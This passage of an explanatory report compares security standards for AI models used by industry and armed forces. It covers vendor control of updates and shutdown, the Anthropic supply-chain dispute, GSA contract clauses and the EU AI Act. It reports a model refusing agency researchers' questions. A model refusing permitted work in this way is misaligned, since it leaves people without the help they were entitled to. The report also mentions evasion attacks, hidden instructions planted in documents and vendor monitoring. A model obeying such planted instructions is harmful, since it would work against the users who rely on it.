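Finally, the armed forces may prefer to keep a flaw secret. US agencies use a formal procedure, the *vulnerabilities equities process*, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw they have found or keep it for their own operations. Suppose the army discovers a paint pattern that hides lorries from its own vehicle spotter and from an enemy's system built on the same open model. If the army stays silent, it can hide its lorries from the enemy, but the supermarket and every other user of the model remain exposed, and the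 enemy may find the pattern too.

Keeping an ordinary software bug secret deprives other users of a patch. A flaw in a model may have no patch, so its users lose less from secrecy, but they still lose the chance to add a human check or stop using the model for risky work. The army could partly protect them by warning that the model misses some vehicles, without describing the paint that causes the misses. Published accounts of S. 5601 don't mention any duty for the department to pass on such a warning.

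## How one standard could serve both defence and industry

A supplier that sells the same classifier to supermarkets and the army would rather follow one set of rules than two. The army would also gain, because it could buy products that already met its requirements instead of waiting for special versions. Both customers need much of the same protection, such as an access log on the server that holds a model's weights. But some requirements differ for good reasons, and a standard that ignored the differences would be too weak for one sector or too strict for the other.

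### What a company and an army need

A bank can tell its auditor, its regulator and often its customers which model it uses and how it tested that model. An army that published the same facts would show an enemy which model to practise attacking. A shared standard can therefore require both to keep test records, but it can't require both to publish the results.

Downtime also affects the two sectors differently. A service that runs 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year (0.001 × 8,760). An online shop can schedule most of that for quiet nights, but an enemy may try to cause an army's outages when they would do the most harm. The army therefore needs a limit on the longest single outage as well as on average downtime. A forward headquarters may also lose its connection for weeks, so it can't use a product that has to contact the vendor's licence server every morning.

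Few companies have to plan for a hostile state taking their equipment apart in a laboratory. A military drone needs memory that erases itself when someone tampers with it, but the same feature in a warehouse scanner would mostly add cost and false alarms.

The two sectors also have different legal powers. Armed forces can order their staff to obey security rules and, with the right authority, attack an intruder's network. A company that broke into an intruder's server would probably commit a crime, even if it only wanted its own files back. In the United States, NIST writes the rules for ordinary federal systems, and the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of government agencies, writes them for national security systems. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the committee and the White House budget office 90 days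 to write a policy for AI in national security systems. They must make it as consistent as possible with the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", which lets them decide how closely the two sets of rules match.

### Who may change or switch off a model

Defence and industry differ most over the vendor's control of a model after the sale. Vendors of commercial AI services usually monitor how people use them and change them at will. If a vendor learns that a certain prompt makes its model reveal private data, it can block that prompt for every customer the same day, and most customers will never notice. In a war this access is dangerous because the vendor could withdraw the model in the middle of an operation, or a spy who had taken over the vendor's update system could alter the copies in every headquarters at once.

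Under NSPM-11, national security agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The grammar leaves unclear whether the exception for government approval covers only modifications or also shutdowns. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies it to both. If it covered only modifications, a vendor could not keep an emergency shutdown switch even if the army wanted it to have one.

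The word "capability" matters because a vendor's promise not to touch the model leaves the connection in place for a hacker to use. Only removing the connection deals with the risks from both the vendor and hackers.

Anthropic's products show how far a military version can depart from a commercial one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes safeguards in Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, that detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't affect the model. This keeps the government's prompts private and removes one way to disable the model remotely. But Anthropic also can't detect a stolen account or an attempt at model extraction,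 so the government has to do that monitoring itself.

Government approval also slows repairs. If a vendor issues a security fix every ten days and a military command takes 30 days to test each one, the command is always about three fixes behind the vendor's other customers. The command could reduce the gap by approving some kinds of change in advance. A new entry in a filter's block list might need only a day of automated tests, while new weights would still need the full trial. The command should also keep the previous version in case a fix causes trouble.

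An off switch can suit both defence and industry if the right person controls it. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible use of AI include "governability", which covers the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A shared standard could require an off switch in every system and let each sector decide who may use it.

Allies that buy American software have a further problem, because NSPM-11 reserves approval for the US government. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for Maven, a battlefield analysis platform made by the American company Palantir and also used by NATO's operational command. According to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, Poland's defence minister said that the servers, the data and "all the keys" would stay in Polish hands. The newsletter points out that nobody has independently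 checked this claim, and that the location of the servers doesn't determine who writes the updates.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic began when the department sought contract terms allowing it to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. OpenAI says its own contracts with the department also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

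The California court ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful, and it remains blocked, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The second law defines supply-chain risk more broadly, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court did not appear to have decided by early December.

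The outcome of the case affects what a standard would need to cover. The majority accepted that the way a vendor trains a model could restrict military operations, even if the vendor can't access the model afterwards. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). If the majority's reading stands, cutting the vendor's connection will not be enough to remove the risk. The buyer would also have to check before deployment which tasks the model refuses.

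Such a check is worthwhile whoever wins. Steptoe reports that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the California court describes. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A trial on the agency's own questions would probably have shown that this version did not suit its work before anyone depended on it.

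### Terms set by the defence buyer

Defence purchasing is one of four routes to shared rules. The Department of Defense puts a security term in its contracts, suppliers change their products to comply, and other customers get the improvement because one version is cheaper to maintain than two. Section 1513 could work this way.

A term spreads to civilian customers when applying it to everyone costs the supplier less than maintaining a separate military version. Suppose a separate version costs $8 million a year. If signing every model file costs $1 million, the supplier will do it for everyone. If giving up remote monitoring for all customers would cost $50 million in fraud and abuse, the supplier will build the separate version. Claude Gov is one such version. Defence purchasing is therefore a good way to spread cheap measures that civilian customers would welcome anyway, but a much worse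 way to spread measures that only an army needs. A supplier may also refuse the term and lose the contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, offers a parallel. On 28 September 2026 it issued a contract clause for large language models that took effect on 19 October. GSA used a "deviation" from its normal rules, which let it apply the clause ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* list these duties, among others:

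- keep government data apart from other customers' data, and don't train models on it without permission
- give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as a replacement model
- report security incidents within 72 hours, send daily updates until they are resolved, and preserve evidence for 90 days
- disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements
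- delete the data at the end of the contract, along with any weights fine-tuned for the government

The clause applies only if the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much broader and covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the draft also banned AI components from non-American companies, and that GSA dropped the ban in June after heavy criticism from industry.

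The GSA clause's 72-hour and 90-day periods match the existing DFARS periods for cyber incidents, and Legal 500 notes that certain reports already required under other federal rules can satisfy GSA's requirement. A supplier could therefore use one form for both customers. The rules on changes differ, because GSA generally wants notice and NSPM-11 requires approval. The supplier could still send both customers the same notice and withhold the military update until the command approves it.

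The clause is hardest on companies that build products on another company's model. They must report changes and incidents that they may learn about only from the model's developer. A small contractor has little power to make a frontier developer promise prompt notice, so GSA's terms may bind only the contractor.

### A civilian baseline with a defence overlay

Under a second approach, everyone follows a civilian list of controls and military suppliers follow some extra ones, as with NIST's overlays. NATO has used this approach for quality management for years. Its publication AQAP-2110 adds military requirements, such as access to the supplier's premises for government inspectors, to ISO 9001, the civilian standard used by factories around the world. A company with an ISO 9001 certificate therefore has to learn only the additions.

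Britain does something similar for cyber security. The Ministry of Defence's standard for suppliers, Def Stan 05-138, has four levels that depend on the risk of the contract. The ministry's certification scheme for that standard also requires Cyber Essentials, a basic certificate that civilian companies use too. A separate ministry directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across British defence. A British supplier of a machine-learning system may therefore have to meet both Cyber Essentials and Def Stan 05-138, and give its military customer the evidence that JSP 936 requires.

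Overlays handle extra requirements better than contradictory ones. Cyber Essentials requires companies to install fixes for serious software flaws within 14 days. That is sensible for an office laptop, but if a similar rule covered models, a military command that needed 30 days to approve new weights would always miss the deadline. Adding another control would not help, so the baseline would have to require a result, such as fixing or containing a serious flaw within 14 days. A bank could then install the new weights, while the command could block the affected function until it had tested them.

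An overlay also depends on the civilian baseline underneath it. If the baseline changes, somebody has to revise the military additions, and if the baseline is late, the overlay is late too. The additions can also pile up until suppliers are in effect following a separate military standard.

### International standards

Both sectors could instead adopt a standard from an international body. The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025 and offered it to ETSI, a European standards organisation with members around the world. ETSI turned it into a technical specification and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. National standards bodies in Europe must adopt European Standards and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, so a British code can become the national standard in dozens of countries.

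EN 304 223 has 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. They include tracking models and data, securing the supply chain, testing, monitoring, and disposing of data and models safely. ETSI gives separate duties to developers, system operators and *data custodians*, who control access to the data. These duties suit both sectors because they depend on what an organisation does with the system. An army that runs a model it bought can carry out the operator's duties and ask its supplier to show that it has met the developer's duties.

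ISO and IEC, the two main worldwide standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security and ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against either standard, but they check how it manages risks, not how well its models resist attack. ISO and IEC have also been working on ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems.

The drawback of an ISO standard is that members have to agree on it, which favours general wording such as "appropriate" testing that a bank and an army can both claim to have done. China and Russia take part in ISO through their national standards bodies, so Western armies will not contribute what they know about attacks on their own systems. An international standard can cover basic security practices, but each country will have to write its own requirements for resisting foreign intelligence services.

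### The EU AI Act and its military exclusion

The European Union has made some of these practices compulsory, though not for its members' armed forces. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024, high-risk AI systems, such as those that judge whether people can repay a loan, must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout their life cycle. Where appropriate, security measures must address data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. These duties had not begun to apply by early December 2026.

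The Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models. Article 55 requires adequate cyber security for any model with *systemic risk* and for its physical infrastructure. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, so the minimum is well below RAND's SL5.

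Article 2 excludes AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers the civilian use of a system sold to both a bank and an army. If the army has its own copy fine-tuned to find vehicles, that copy is exempt, but the developer still has to protect the underlying general-purpose model if it also sells that model in the EU. European armies therefore get some benefit from the Act when they buy products built on commercial models, but none when they use purely military systems.

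The Act leaves open which standard a supplier should follow. The European Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that companies can use to show compliance, so a certificate for EN 304 223 would not be enough by itself. A company that adjusts its model to comply with the Act may also have to tell GSA, because GSA's clause covers changes made to meet a foreign government's requirements. The clause does not ban such changes, but a shared standard would not remove any need to disclose them.

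### Accepting the other sector's certificates

The remaining option is to keep both rulebooks unchanged and stop repeating checks. Suppose a bank's auditor needs 40 days to examine a supplier and a military assessor needs 60. If the assessor would spend 25 of those 60 days on controls the auditor has already checked, accepting the auditor's results cuts the total from 100 days to 75.

American cloud security already works partly this way. According to the California court, Claude was authorised in June 2025 through FedRAMP, the civilian programme, for use at FedRAMP's High level and the Department of Defense's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest levels for unclassified information. This authorisation was not enough for classified projects, for which Anthropic also needed a facility clearance that took 18 months of vetting.

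NATO members also accept one another's inspections. Under a standardisation agreement, STANAG 4107, one member's government inspectors can check a supplier's quality management on behalf of another, so a Polish buyer can rely on American inspectors at an American factory. A similar arrangement could work for model security if the two governments trusted each other enough to share the results. But each member decides whether to adopt a NATO standard, so coverage can be patchy.

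Accepting certificates costs little, but it passes errors from one sector to the other. If a civilian auditor overlooks a forgotten copy of the weights, the army will overlook it too. CMMC's record is a reason to check a sample of accepted certificates. The certificate must also cover the product being used. A certificate for the commercial version of Claude would be little evidence of how Claude Gov is monitored or updated, even if both ran in the same building.

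### One model in a bank and a military command

An American company might sell versions of one language model to a bank in the EU and an American military command. The bank's version reads loan applications and recommends decisions, while the command's summarises intelligence reports and suggests supply routes. The table sorts the main controls by whether the command could accept them in the form the bank uses.

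| Control | For the bank | For the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | Check the signature before loading | The same | Carries over |
| Access to the weights | Few people and programs, every access logged | The same | Carries over |
| Customer data | Kept out of training for other customers | The same | Carries over |
| Origin of training data | Recorded by the developer | The same | Carries over |
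| Hosting | Commercial cloud, apart from other customers | Isolated classified network | Needs strengthening |
| Staff checks | Employment and criminal records | Security clearances | Needs strengthening |
| Testing | Fraudsters who hide instructions in applications | A red team that imitates a foreign state | Needs strengthening |
| Fallback | Loan officers take over for a few days | Staff plan by hand for weeks, perhaps without a network | Needs strengthening |
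| Monitoring | The vendor watches for abuse | The vendor sees nothing | Conflicts |
| Updates | The vendor installs them at once | The command approves them first | Conflicts |
| Disabling | The vendor may have to do it | The vendor must be unable to | Conflicts |
| Disclosure | Supervisors and rejected applicants can ask for explanations | The version and test results stay secret | Conflicts |

The conflict over disabling comes from law as well as preference. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a company that finds its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. NSPM-11 takes the opposite approach to disabling. Because the Act excludes military systems, a vendor can obey both rules, but it can't give its defence and industrial customers the same remote controls.

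The vendor could build the update and monitoring tools as separate components and leave them out of the command's version. Both customers would share the base model, the signing system and the training records, which an assessor could check once. Two shorter assessments would then cover the bank's remote connection and the command's isolated network. For each control where the customers' needs conflict, the standard would require each customer to state who carries it out and how quickly. For example, the bank would write that the vendor blocks a dangerous prompt within a day, while the command would name its own security team and the officer who approves updates.

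Only some of the testing would carry over between customers. Hidden instructions in a loan application and in a captured document exploit the same weakness, so each customer's testers should see the other's successful attacks where secrecy allows. But a good score on loan applications would not show that the command's version gives sound advice about supply routes. The command would also have to test for refusals, because a model that declines to discuss explosives may suit a bank but be useless for planning an ammunition convoy.

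The shared core raises the question of who pays for the extra security. If both versions have the same weights, the vendor has to guard the bank's copy to the command's standard as well. Fine-tuning the command's copy would make the weights differ, but a thief could still use the bank's copy to practise attacks on the command's. If the extra security costs $12 million a year, splitting it among 400 commercial customers comes to $30,000 each, and the bank would be paying for protection against a threat that mainly concerns the command. If the Department of Defense pays, it subsidises the vendor's commercial business. The department has the stronger reason to pay, because it could then make the money conditional on inspecting every place where the vendor keeps the weights.
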